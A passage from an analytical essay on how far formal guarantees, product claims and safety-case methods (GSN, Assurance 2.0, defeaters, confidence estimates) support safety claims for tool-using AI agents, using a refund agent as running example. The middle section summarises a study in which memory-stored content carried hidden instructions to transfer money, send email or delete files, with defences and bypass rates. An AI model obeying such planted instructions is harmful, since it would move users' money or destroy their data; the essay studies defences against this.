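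The certificate applies only if the real errors stay within its stated range. Delattre and colleagues injected faults into the software that assembles the records. With stale source labels and two other kinds of fault, the scores stayed within 0.10 of the correct value at least 95% of the time. Two more kinds, including fields in the wrong order, produced larger errors. Old data was a bigger problem, because scores for the same card could drift by more than 0.10 after about ten seconds. As the system accepted older records, the rate of wrongly allowed actions rose from 1.8% to 7.1%. All of these errors came from records outside the stated range, where the certificate didn't apply, so none of them made it false.

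The combination CAGE guards against occurs in real rules. In France, for example, the income ceiling for social housing depends on the zone, so a wrong zone and a small error in income could together change the outcome. Nobody has measured how often this happens with deployed agents.

CAGE works best when most legitimate cases are well inside the limit, but the shop's refunds are not. Under a rule that a refund may not exceed the price paid, a full refund is exactly at the limit. If the recorded price might be even a dollar too high, CAGE would have to send every full refund to a person. CAGE also certifies only the decision to act on a result, so it would not reveal that the refund tool sends a receipt.

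### Guaranteed Safe AI

A programme called *Guaranteed Safe AI* would extend this reasoning from single tools to everything an AI system affects. Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in 2024. It asks for three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
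- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, open to checking by others, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the refund agent, the specification might be that the shop has at most a 1% chance of losing more than $2,000 a month to wrong refunds. The world model would then have to cover the payment service, the order database and the customers, including how customers behave once they learn that the agent accepts their claims.

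The main criticism, essentially Smith's, is that the proof would hold only relative to the world model, and people are far harder to model than chips. If the model leaves out something important, the proof remains valid but doesn't prevent the harm. Writing the models and proofs also takes a lot of work. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this bottleneck, which Moon and Varshney tried to ease with language models.

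Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can give probabilities, or a range of possibilities where nobody knows the probabilities, and people can test it against experience. The outcomes it allows only have to include what really happens, which is the condition *T*(*s*, *c*) ∈ *M*(*s*, *c*) again. Engineers already work this way when they design a bridge for more weight than they expect it to carry.

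This reply is convincing for narrow systems with well-understood surroundings. Elsewhere, a verifier may be able to prove very little from a model that assumes little enough to be trusted. If the shop's model assumes that any customer may lie about anything, a verifier can't show that most refunds will be deserved. It can show that no account will receive more than $500 a day, provided that the payment service carries out its instructions correctly, but the shop could already get that guarantee by keeping a daily total for each account and blocking any refund that would exceed the limit.

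## How product pages and papers claim more than a control shows

Developers often first read about a control on a product page or in an abstract, where writers have little room for conditions. They may then copy a claim into a safety case as if someone had proved it. A quick way to test such a claim is to imagine the control working perfectly and look for a case in which the claim would still be false.

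### When a type becomes a value

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. Without the `strict` setting, the model might write the number as text, such as "two". With it, according to Anthropic, "the response always contains passengers: 2". That wording was still on the page in November 2026.

The grammar guarantees an integer, which could be 3. A longer example on the same page guarantees even less, because its flight-search schema makes the number of passengers optional. A valid call may give any number from 1 to 10 or leave it out. In another example, a user plans a trip for two with one tool for flights and another for hotels. A flight search for two travellers and a hotel search for one guest would both be valid, because each schema constrains only its own call.

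An accurate claim would be that if the call includes `passengers`, the value is an integer that the schema allows. Anthropic comes close to this further down the page, where a short list of guarantees covers only that the call matches the schema and that the tool's name is valid.

Most developers will understand what Anthropic meant by the 2. I worry more about the page's line "No need to validate and retry tool calls". A developer who takes it literally may remove the validator, which would catch a truncated call or a refund above a limit the decoder doesn't enforce.

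The software company Red Hat similarly claimed in a June 2025 post that "vLLM guarantees syntactically and semantically valid JSON". vLLM is an open-source program for running language models. The post still contained that sentence a year later. Its example schema has fields for a person's name, age and student status. Constrained decoding can guarantee that the age is an integer, but an integer can still be an impossible age, such as −40.

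Programmers sometimes call JSON "semantically valid" when it fits its schema as well as parsing, and Red Hat may have meant only that. "vLLM guarantees JSON that fits the schema" would be clearer, and true as long as the decoder supports everything in the schema. The same post's nickname for vLLM, the "format police", is also more accurate. The post suggests a date pattern that requires four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, which accepts impossible dates such as 2026-99-99.

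### When consistency becomes intention

AWS follows several examples of what Cedar Analysis can detect with the sentence "Organizations need mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended." This states a need without promising that the product meets it, but its placement makes it read like a description of the product.

The faulty gift-card policy is a counterexample. It passes every check AWS describes, and its behavior is completely certain, but it refunds gift cards that the manager wanted to exclude. An accurate claim would be that Cedar Analysis can prove how a set of policies treats every possible request, but people have to decide whether that is what they intended.

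AWS is more careful elsewhere on the page, where it says that the analysis detects "possible logical errors". In its comparison of two discount policies, the output marks the new policy as "More permissive". The proof is the same whether the company wanted to sell more limited-edition products in bulk or somebody edited the wrong line, so it doesn't establish whether the change is right or a mistake.

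### When a conditional theorem gets an unconditional title

The full title of Moon and Varshney's paper is *Containment Verification: AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment*. Their theorem has two assumptions:

1. In an abstract model of the agent framework, every step obeys the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI outputs.
2. Every step in a more detailed model of the framework matches a step in the abstract model, in a way that carries the policy over.

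Every step in the detailed model therefore obeys the policy, whatever the AI outputs. To apply this result to a deployed agent, a developer must also assume that the detailed model includes all of the agent's outside effects.

"Independent of alignment" is a fair description of that conclusion, because the proof doesn't assume that the AI chooses well, but "AI safety" is much too broad. The policy that Moon and Varshney verified for PocketFlow lets an agent read only files in its workspace, call only tools on a list, and take only a set number of steps. If a shop put `issue_refund` on the list, the agent could follow the policy and still refund every customer who asked until it ran out of steps. Whether it would do that depends on the model's alignment.

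A more exact title might be *Proof That an Agent Framework Enforces Its Action Policy Whatever the Model Outputs*. Moon and Varshney state nearly all the conditions their title omits. Their limitations section covers effects that bypass the framework, rules that hold only because a list is empty, and differences between the formal model and the running Python code. They also exclude truthfulness and deception, which a rule about typed actions can't express. They warn that if a framework offers a general shell, its guarantee is only as strong as the shell, and their impact statement calls a verified framework "not a complete safety solution".

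Sterling (2026) makes a stronger claim with fewer qualifications in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*. Sterling writes in the abstract that runs of the paper's system, Agentic Redux, are "semantically guaranteed to be correct" in suitable domains.

In Agentic Redux, each agent sees part of the system's recorded state and proposes changes to a central checker. The checker is ordinary code that tests the proposed new state against *invariants*, rules that must always hold. In Sterling's example, two agents share a $100,000 budget, and one proposes spending $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either payment fits the budget, but agents acting independently could make both and overspend by $5,000. The checker considers the proposals one at a time and rejects whichever comes second.

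Sterling's main theorem is that if the recorded state satisfies the invariants at the start, every later state does too. This holds because only the checker can change the state, and it accepts a change only if the result passes every test. The theorem proves that the state never breaks the declared rules, but not that the state is correct.

Sterling built the system for an Arizona health programme that limits how many drug tests it pays for, depending on how recently a patient tested positive. Sterling wanted to tell people "with 100% accuracy" whether the programme would cover a test. If a lab result arrives late or somebody misread the regulations when writing an invariant, the system can approve a test that the programme won't pay for. The theorem still holds, because the recorded state satisfies every declared rule.

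The paper has no limitations section, but its section on threats contains the most important conditions. It puts badly specified invariants out of scope. It also excludes the accurate recording of outside events, which Sterling leaves to the harness, the software around the agents. This fits poorly with the introduction's promise that, in some domains, the right architecture means "you never have to swap out the harness, ever". A human supervisor can also override the invariants, and the theorem covers this case only if every human decision happens to preserve them.

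The two papers also differ in the evidence for their proofs. Dafny checked Moon and Varshney's. A language model wrote about 90% of Sterling's appendix, and Sterling found errors in earlier drafts before deciding that the final proofs looked right. I don't think this matters much for the main theorem, which is simple enough to follow by hand. The problem is that the word "correct" implies more than the theorem proves.

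Product pages drop conditions in the same way. AWS calls its gateway "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", but explains only in the next paragraph that enforcement is limited to tool traffic that goes through the gateway.

### When a measured zero becomes a guarantee

Tests of defences often end with a table in which the best one let no attacks succeed. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, argues that two such zeros can mean very different things, depending on what produced them. Yin sorts defences into levels by what their verdicts rest on:

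| Level | Basis of the verdict | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | a language model's own word | nothing |
| L1 | rules that a developer wrote, such as a keyword list | whatever it checked follows the rules |
| L2 | objective facts, such as events the platform recorded | whatever it checked is correct, but it may have missed something |
| L3 | a system whose limits a program can fully decide, such as a sandbox | one property always holds, under stated conditions |
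| L4 | the same kind of system, covering more | every property specified for a whole domain holds, under stated conditions |
| L5 | none exists | everything is safe, which is impossible to guarantee |

Yin then tested four defences on a small agent that used DeepSeek's chat model. The agent stored outside content in its memory, and some of that content had hidden instructions to transfer money, send email, delete files or post comments. An attack counted as a success only if it changed something, such as the balance in a test ledger. There were 30 malicious scenarios and 20 benign ones. Yin ran each malicious scenario with 12 kinds of attack, for 360 attacks per defence.

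The first of the four defences was a hardened prompt, which told the model to ignore instructions in outside content. A keyword filter looked for words such as "transfer" and "delete". A confirmation gate blocked high-risk tools unless the platform had recorded a confirmation, which the model could not write itself. A schema sandbox checked each argument's type and range and compared recipients with an approved list. Yin also combined the defences into two stacks of two.

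| Defence | Level | Attacks that succeeded | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 33.3% | 100% |
| hardened prompt | L0 | 0% | 0% |
| keyword filter | L1 | 20.0% | 100% |
| confirmation gate | L1/L2 | 0% | 100% |
| schema sandbox | L3 | 6.7% | 100% |
| prompt + filter | L0 + L1 | 0% | 0% |
| gate + sandbox | L1/L2 + L3 | 0% | 100% |

Both stacks stopped every attack, but the prompt and filter also stopped every benign task, so they got the same score as an agent that does nothing.

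The two zero results also have different causes. With the prompt and filter, the model still proposed the malicious action in 23.3% of cases, but mostly left the arguments empty, so nothing happened. That result depends on how one model reacts to one prompt. With the gate and sandbox, the model proposed the malicious action about half the time. When the attacker knew how the defences worked, the figure rose to 56.7%, and the gate blocked all of those calls because the confirmation record was missing.

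The most useful result for this subject is for the schema sandbox alone. It let through 6.7% of attacks, and 20.0% when the attacker could revise an attack after each block. The sandbox did not malfunction, since the attacker had chosen wrong but valid calls, with arguments that the schema allowed.

The table also shows that adding the sandbox to the gate made no measurable difference, since the gate alone had already reached zero without blocking a benign task. Yin argues that the two have different functions, with the gate controlling whether an action may run and the sandbox limiting what it may access. That is sensible design advice, but this experiment doesn't test it.

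Zero successes in 360 attacks would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 0.8%, and perhaps higher, since the attacks came from only 30 scenarios. The gate's design provides a better argument for it, and supports a claim such as "No action that the gate covers runs without a confirmation record, provided that the model can't write to that record." Yin adds that a confirmation authorises an action without showing that the action is correct.

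Yin goes further, writing of the gate and sandbox's zero that "nothing can move V's within its ODD". V is the stack's label, and ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions under which a guarantee applies. The stack was less solid on the banking tasks in AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| prompt stack | 1.9% | 87.7% |
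| gate + sandbox | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| AgentDojo's tool filter | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Three of 576 attacks got past the gate and sandbox, all by changing a password. The gate's rule only compared recipients with an approved list, and a password change has no recipient. Yin counts these failures as outside the ODD, but it's hard to see why, since the gate already classed password changes as high-risk. If every failure is treated as outside the ODD, no result can count against the guarantee.

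The gate in this test was also a different control, which allowed transfers to six known account numbers instead of checking for a recorded confirmation. One legitimate task asked the agent to pay a new landlord whose account number was the same as the attacker's, so no list of allowed accounts could permit the rent payment and still block the attacks.

The prompt stack, which had blocked every benign task in Yin's own test, completed more tasks here than the undefended agent. It failed 11 times and the other stack three times, which suggests a difference but could be chance. On AgentDojo's travel, office and messaging tasks, the gate and sandbox did not clearly change the attack success rate. Yin's audit also found 11 attacks that the benchmark's own checks had missed, so a reported success rate of zero can result from the scoring as well as the defence.

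### How far to trust the levels

Yin's levels help a developer identify what a verdict is based on, but they don't rank defences by how well they work. The schema sandbox has the highest level of the four, yet it let through attacks that the lower-level gate stopped. An L3 guarantee is complete for one property, and an attack may target a different one.

The evidence for the levels is thin. Two language models agreed on the levels of 20 of 22 security defences, but the models belonged to the same family, and Yin was the only human rater. Under earlier versions of the rules, Yin's ratings matched the models' exactly in only 50% to 61% of cases. Before looking at the results, Yin also wrote 16 predictions about how defences would fail, but reports only 12 of them. Ten of those were right, and in the other two Yin had to revise the defence's level. Four of the ten rested on little more than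 papers' abstracts.

A smaller experiment in the same paper applies the idea to judges. Two language models judged a pool of proposals and had to give their verdicts as JSON that fitted a schema. The 8-billion-parameter model often cited proposals that didn't exist. The 14-billion-parameter model never did, but in 40% of rounds its totals contradicted its own itemised list. The experiment covered only one topic and at most 30 rounds for each judge, so the rates mean little. Still, a monitor that accepts any well-formed "pass" from a judge would have accepted those verdicts.

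### Faramesh's non-goals

Fatmi's account of Faramesh is a good example of how to state limits. It lists the non-goals in one line: "Prevent hallucinated intent; secure tool internals; mitigate privileged misuse." Fatmi adds that the design assumes an authorisation check on every path to execution and does not cover hidden side effects of tools.

Someone writing a safety case for the refund agent could work directly from that list. The coffee machine refund, with its wrong date, falls under hallucinated intent. The payment service's unexpected receipt falls under tool internals, and an employee approving refunds for friends falls under privilege misuse. Each needs its own evidence, and the list makes clear that Faramesh doesn't provide it.

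Fatmi is less careful in the abstract, claiming a "formal guarantee" that autonomous systems "can safely interact with critical infrastructure" and excluding the correctness of the agent's intent only in the next sentence. An authorised command to open the wrong valve would satisfy everything Faramesh enforces. Fatmi can claim only that no action runs without an explicit permit, provided that every tool refuses requests without one.

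Fatmi also requires Faramesh to give two requests the same standard form if and only if they have the same effects. Software can do this for a tool with a few typed fields by putting them in a fixed order, filling in defaults and replacing listed synonyms such as "prod" for "production". For a tool that runs arbitrary scripts, software would have to decide whether any two programs do the same thing, which Rice's theorem rules out. In Fatmi's test, 10,000 runs produced a single form, which is good evidence about reordered fields and synonyms but not about scripts.

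### When the narrow guarantee is enough

Vendors can fairly reply that many customers want only the narrow guarantee. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) lists data extraction, filling databases and passing one agent's output to another as uses for schema enforcement. A company that loads 50,000 receipts into a database needs a number in every price field, because a single "about $12" could stop the import. The word "guarantee" is accurate for the import itself, and the company can estimate how many prices are wrong by checking a sample against the original receipts.

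Vendors can't reasonably be expected to warn in every sentence of documentation that values may be wrong, but they can usually avoid overclaiming by naming what they guarantee. OpenAI tells developers they needn't validate or retry "incorrectly formatted responses". That wording is only slightly longer than Anthropic's line about tool calls, and it doesn't suggest that correctly formatted responses need no checking.

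Google's documentation makes a similarly restrained claim of "predictable, type-safe results". Developers can still mislead themselves by how they name fields. One of Google's examples, a schema for moderating content, has a true-or-false field called `is_safe`. Schema enforcement guarantees only that the field, when it appears, contains true or false.

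## How safety cases keep kinds of guarantee apart

A developer who copies a vendor's guarantee into a safety case still has to connect it to the claim that the agent is safe. In prose, a "therefore" can make that connection without anyone noticing. Safety engineers usually draw their arguments as diagrams, which show each inference so that a reviewer can ask what justifies it.

### The two notations

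In *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998, an argument is a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) lists GSN's six main elements. The examples below come from an argument that the refund agent never pays more than $500 at a time.

| Element | Purpose | Example |
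|---|---|---|
| Goal | states a claim | No single refund exceeds $500 |
| Strategy | explains how smaller goals support a larger one | Argue separately about each route to the payment service |
| Solution | supplies evidence | Results of sending oversized refunds through the gateway |
| Context | fixes how to read a goal or strategy | A list of the routes |
| Assumption | states what the author takes to be true | The list is complete |
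| Justification | explains why an approach is acceptable | Different controls protect each route, so each needs its own tests |

GSN also uses a hollow diamond under a goal to mark unfinished work. If the shop hasn't yet looked at the scripts its staff run by hand, the diagram can show that gap.

*Claims-Arguments-Evidence* (CAE) has fewer kinds of element, but its developers have standardised the steps between claims. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived a set of blocks from the structure of real cases. There are five:

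| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | makes a vague claim precise | "No unacceptable loss" becomes "Wrong refunds cost under $2,000 a month" |
| Decomposition | splits a claim into parts | One claim for each of the agent's three tools |
| Calculation | works out one quantity from others | A weekly limit on losses from the daily cap |
| Substitution | supports a claim with one about a different object or property | "The gateway's code enforces the cap" supports "The running gateway enforces the cap" |
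| Evidence incorporation | ties a claim to evidence | A test log supports "The gateway blocked all 200 oversized refunds" |

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a stricter method that allows only these five kinds of step. Each step needs a written justification and usually a *side-claim*, an extra claim that must be true for the step to be valid. For the split by tool, the side-claim is that the agent has no fourth tool and that no harm comes from using the three together.

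### From a valid call to a safe one

Arguments about tool calls usually go wrong when "the call is valid" stands in for "the call is safe". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, make this substitution easier to notice by separating what evidence is from what it means. For example, a *measured* claim might be that tests reached a certain level of coverage, and the *useful* claim above it might be that the program contains no unreachable code. A substitution block connects the two, and its author has to explain why the useful claim follows from the measured one.

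For the refund agent, the tempting argument looks like this:

- *S*, the measured claim: every refund call that ran was valid.
- *W*, the side-claim: the shop should pay every refund that a valid call requests.
- *C*, the useful claim: the shop should have paid every refund that ran.

The step has the form (*W* ∧ *S*) → *C*, where ∧ means "and". It is logically flawless, and a validator can make *S* true. But *W* is false, as the coffee machine refund with the wrong date showed. If an author leaves *W* out, the diagram shows *S* supporting *C* with no visible error.

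Writing down the side-claim also helps find a conclusion that the evidence does support. Suppose *C* is only that no refund exceeded $500. The side-claim would be that valid calls never contain an amount above $500 and that the tool pays exactly the amount in the call. The shop can check this by reading the validator's code and making test payments.

Sometimes the measured claim is wrong too. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of American bombers in the Second World War. Planes returned with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. This seemed to show that the fuselage needed armour, but the count covered only planes that survived, so it showed where a plane could take damage and still return. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised adding armour where there were no holes. A shop that judged its agent by customer complaints would make a similar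 mistake, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain.

### How much a piece of evidence weighs

Evidence can be accurate and still be worthless for a particular claim. To test this, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measures from confirmation theory, a branch of philosophy about how evidence supports beliefs. One comes from the codebreaking work of Turing and Good:

weight = log [ *P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*) ]

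Here *P*(*E* | *C*) is the probability of seeing the evidence *E* if the claim *C* is true, and *P*(*E* | not *C*) is its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a weight of log 1, which is zero.

This applies to constrained decoding. Let *C* be "this refund is correct" and *E* be "this call fits the schema". When the decoder works and the output finishes, the call fits the schema whether or not the refund is correct. The probability of *E* is therefore 1 given either *C* or not-*C*, so fitting the schema is no evidence that the refund is correct.

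Comparing the amount with the price in the order record, by contrast, gives useful though far from conclusive evidence that a refund is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of correct refunds match the record and 20% of wrong ones do. A match then has a weight of log<sub>10</sub>(0.99/0.20), or about 0.69.

The measure also shows why more of the same evidence soon stops helping. After a thousand successful tests, another success is already expected. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise looking for a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code. They mostly recommend rough judgements over exact numbers, since it is already useful to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

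### Safety arguments and confidence arguments

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed splitting a safety case in two. The *safety argument* contains only claims about the system and how it prevents harm. A separate *confidence argument* gives the reasons to believe the safety argument. The researchers complained that people writing safety cases mixed the two and included anything that might bear on safety, which made the cases long and hid their weak points.

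Each link in the safety argument makes one of three kinds of assertion, and each can have its own piece of confidence argument:

- an *asserted inference*, that the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one;
- an *asserted context*, that background material such as a list of hazards is right for this system;
- an *asserted solution*, that the evidence is trustworthy and suits the claim.

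The author then has to give grounds for believing the assertion, identify the gaps in knowledge about it, and show that the remaining gaps are tolerable. A gap may be tolerable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the argument would still hold if the assertion were false.

Hawkins and colleagues use the example of an insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document. One gap in the argument is that the word processor might have corrupted the document. They answer that nobody has reported such a fault, and that tests of the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document. Another gap is that patients might modify their pumps, so that even an accurate document would no longer describe the pump in use.

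Separating the safety argument from the confidence argument keeps an impressive proof about a tool-using agent from making a narrow claim look broad. The claim that the gateway blocks refunds above $500 belongs in the safety argument, while the fact that Lean checked the proof belongs in the confidence argument, attached to that claim alone. Better proofs can then raise confidence in the $500 limit without appearing to show that customers deserve their refunds.

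Hawkins and colleagues accept that most safety arguments are *inductive*, meaning that the smaller claims make the larger one probable without proving it. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be *deductive*, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones and the side-claim are. They argue that a step that only "strongly suggests" its conclusion is either a fallacy or missing a premise.

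The stricter demand moves the uncertainty from the step to the side-claim, since nobody can prove a side-claim such as "we have identified every hazard". This still seems worth the trouble for agents. A reviewer might accept "the calls are valid, so the agent is probably safe" because it is vague, but once somebody writes down the side-claim "the shop should pay every refund that a valid call requests", it is plainly false.

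### Formal proof as evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby treat a mathematical proof as a calculation done outside the safety case. Its result enters the case as evidence for a claim such as "this source code satisfies this specification", and other claims have to cover the methods and tools. They quote Cliff Jones, a pioneer of formal methods, who wrote that whether a specification does something useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument".

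A proof about the refund monitor therefore contributes to at least four claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's code satisfies the formal policy | the completed proof | a step that nobody proved |
| The proof checker is reliable | its record, or a second checker | a bug in the checker |
| The model in the proof fits the running system | tests, network rules, code review | a route to the payment service outside the gateway |
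| The policy says what the shop meant | cases that the manager has worked through | "and" where the manager meant "or" |

The 16 bugs that Fonseca's team found in verified systems all concern the last three rows. A safety case that cites a proof as one item of evidence for "the monitor is correct" hides those rows, even if the proof has no flaws.

Models also contain deliberate simplifications. *Understanding* (2026), a paper that connects Assurance 2.0 with the philosopher Catherine Elgin's work, calls these "felicitous falsehoods" and suggests justifying them with side-claims. For example, a proof might treat the payment service as instantaneous. This false assumption is harmless if the limit applies to single refunds, but it matters if the limit applies to the daily total, because a second refund may arrive before the monitor has counted the first.

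The aviation software standard DO-178C addresses a related gap, between code and its purpose. At its three most demanding levels, developers need both high-level requirements and detailed low-level ones, while the next level down needs only high-level requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that people can have more confidence in two short steps from code to purpose than in one long step.

Yan and colleagues automate part of this work for robots. An engineer uses a template to write a requirement in restricted English. Software turns it into a formal statement, sends that to a suitable verification tool and puts the result into the safety case. If the robot's software model changes, the tools can check everything again, so the case doesn't keep citing a proof about an old version. A person still has to rewrite any requirement that changes.

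Templates give each sentence a fixed formal meaning, which avoids much of the guesswork in free translation. The engineer may still choose the wrong sentence, and the argument still needs a side-claim that the software model matches the robot.

Despite these conditions, proofs can help support reliability claims that testing alone can't. The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion hours, which would take about 115,000 years to test on one aircraft. Without other information, a system that has run for *n* hours without failure has only about a 50% chance of running for another *n* without one. But if engineers already have 95% confidence that the system contains no critical faults, the same test supports a prediction of about 10*n* hours. Proofs can help justify that prior confidence. This argument is weaker for an agent if its model or its customers keep changing,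 because earlier hours are then weaker evidence about later ones.

### Defeaters and remaining doubts

Developers are not in the best position to doubt their own arguments. Assurance 2.0 makes the search for defeaters part of the safety case. A *rebutting defeater* is evidence against a claim, such as a log entry showing a $600 refund. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the fact that the tests used last year's gateway. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GSN has an extension for recording both.

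A reviewer can start with a vague doubt and attach it to any part of the diagram. Somebody then investigates, with three possible outcomes:

1. The doubt is wrong. The authors record why and keep the exchange for later reviewers.
2. The doubt is right. The authors change the system or the argument.
3. The doubt is right but trivial. The authors accept it openly as a residual risk.

Until one of these happens, the claim counts as unsupported, but it isn't necessarily false. For example, if a refund fails a date check, the check no longer supports paying it, but the customer may still deserve the money.

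Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for a finished safety case is *indefeasibility*. The case's writers must have answered or consciously accepted every known doubt, and must be confident that no credible new information would change the decision. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a two-page summary, states the practical rule more simply: the writers must refute every defeater or identify it as a residual risk.

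A reviewer can check that rule by reading the record, but it is much harder to check the confidence that nothing important is missing. A shop that doesn't know that the payment service emails receipts could answer every doubt on its list and sincerely believe that the case was complete. The standard is therefore most useful as a reason to keep searching and to involve people who know different parts of the system.

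Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, address the records themselves. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 things that a good record of a defeater should contain, including who raised it, which version of the system it concerned and what should prompt another look. They arranged these under six questions. A card for the receipts might read:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The payment service emails receipts that the monitor never sees |
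| Who? | An engineer who used to work on payments |
| When? | During a test of version 3, before launch |
| Where? | `issue_refund`, for accounts whose email address changed in the past day |
| Why? | A thief who took over the account could learn what the customer bought |
| How? | Turn receipts off for those accounts, and test again whenever the service changes |

The last entry is probably the most valuable. Without it, the shop could fix the problem, then bring it back a year later by replacing its payment service. Gohar and colleagues also want authors to keep rejected challenges, since a later change may make one of them valid. They demonstrated the cards on two case studies but left user studies for later, so nobody yet knows whether the cards help people find more defeaters or only describe them better.

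### Putting a number on confidence

Managers who have to approve an agent may want one figure for how far to trust its safety case. One simple measure is a count of resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probabilities", written *x*|*y*, where *y* is the number of defeaters and *x* is the number resolved. Even with a high score such as 9|10, the unresolved defeater might be that the agent can bypass the gateway. The safety case's authors can also raise the score by adding trivial doubts and answering them.

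In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby gave two ways to combine probabilities. If a claim depends on *n* parts and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the confidence in part *i*, then

- *product*: confidence = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>
- *sum of doubts*: confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + … + (1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)].

The sum of doubts is more cautious, because it doesn't require the parts to be independent.

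*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both methods to part of an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. That part has only seven components, but reaching 95% confidence overall requires 99.3% confidence in each. With 95% in each, multiplying them would give about 70% overall. An argument with 30 components would need about 99.8% in each to reach 95%.

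Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify such figures, especially for judgements about the future. They tried to make the estimates less subjective with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. They used only language models as the experts, which makes an estimate easier to repeat and inspect. But models with similar training may share the same mistakes, so repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy.

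The 99.3% result depends on a structure in which every part has to hold. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note that they no longer recommend either formula for general use, because newer methods account for how the parts support the claim. With the older formulas, deleting a piece of the argument, evidence included, oddly raised the calculated confidence.

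Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier proposals for calculating confidence and got implausible results from all of them by changing the inventors' own examples. Barrett and colleagues found that the process of making estimates improved the safety case even when the numbers were hard to defend. That is a sensible reason to make estimates, but it doesn't justify presenting a figure such as "95% safe" as the safety case's headline result.

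A developer can also choose what uncertainty to allow for in the claim. "The agent never pays a wrong refund" is strong but deserves little confidence. "Wrong refunds will cost less than $2,000 a month" is weaker, but the shop might be able to support it well.

### Contracts between layers

Most safety cases for agents will combine proofs about software with estimates of how often a model makes mistakes. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose joining the two with *assume-guarantee contracts*. Under such a contract, if an assumption holds, a component will provide a guarantee with some probability. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

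In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check whether the residents are well and hydrated, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

- The *user layer* checks the plan against the request, the rules and ethical limits, before anyone observes the world. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The *operational layer* checks whether the robot may act in current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way.
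- The *functional layer* controls movement. It stops the robot when a resident walks into the corridor.

Let *U*, *O* and *F* be the events that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. Then

*P*(safe) = *P*(*U*) × *P*(*O* | *U*) × *P*(*F* | *O* and *U*).

The paper's illustrative figures give 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. The formula correctly combines the two kinds of guarantee. A proven control contributes a factor of 1 if its assumptions hold, and it leaves the other factors unchanged. Bensalem and colleagues also recognise that a deterministic check can be wrong. Their operational layer always gives the same answer for the same representation of the world, but they set its overall probability of success at 0.90.

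All three contracts can hold while a resident goes without needed water, because their definition of "safe" does not cover that failure. Suppose the robot visits a dehydrated resident, wrongly concludes that no water is needed and leaves. The user layer's guarantee held because the plan correctly included the step "bring water if needed". The other two contracts also held, since conditions in the room were acceptable and the robot hit nobody.

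This happens because the proposal assumes that a system can settle questions of meaning before it observes the world. Bensalem and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that physical actions are often irreversible. That justifies checking a plan before the agent acts, but not before it gathers information. For example, a shop's agent can call `get_order` without changing anything, and nobody could judge the refund without the result.

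The false claim about the coffee grinder would also get past the first two layers, since neither the request nor the shop's records reveal the lie.

The title's phrase "structurally required" is also too strong for agents that only use software. The functional layer deals with forces, speeds and collisions, which don't arise for an agent that issues refunds. A developer could redefine that layer as the running tool, but the paper's proof that three layers are necessary is about a physical path through the world.

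The numerical example has two further problems. It presents this formula as a lower bound on safety:

1 − (sum of the three failure rates) + (sum of the rates at which each pair fails together).

The exact probability also subtracts the rate at which all three layers fail together. The formula leaves that out, so it gives an upper bound on the true value. In the paper's own figures, the "lower bound" is 0.830 and the exact value is 0.826. A safety case that used the formula could overstate safety.

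The paper also calculates the same probability in two exact ways and gets 0.826 and 0.857, because the inputs are inconsistent. The first calculation assumes that the user and operational layers fail together 2% of the time, which implies that *P*(*O* | *U*) is about 0.92, while the second uses 0.94. The numbers are only illustrative, but the mismatch shows how easily people can combine estimates that no single system could satisfy. Bensalem and colleagues say nobody can yet estimate the real probabilities reliably, partly because the same language model may affect several layers. They describe their formulas as targets for certification, not as certificates anyone could use now.

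### Confirmation bias and paperwork

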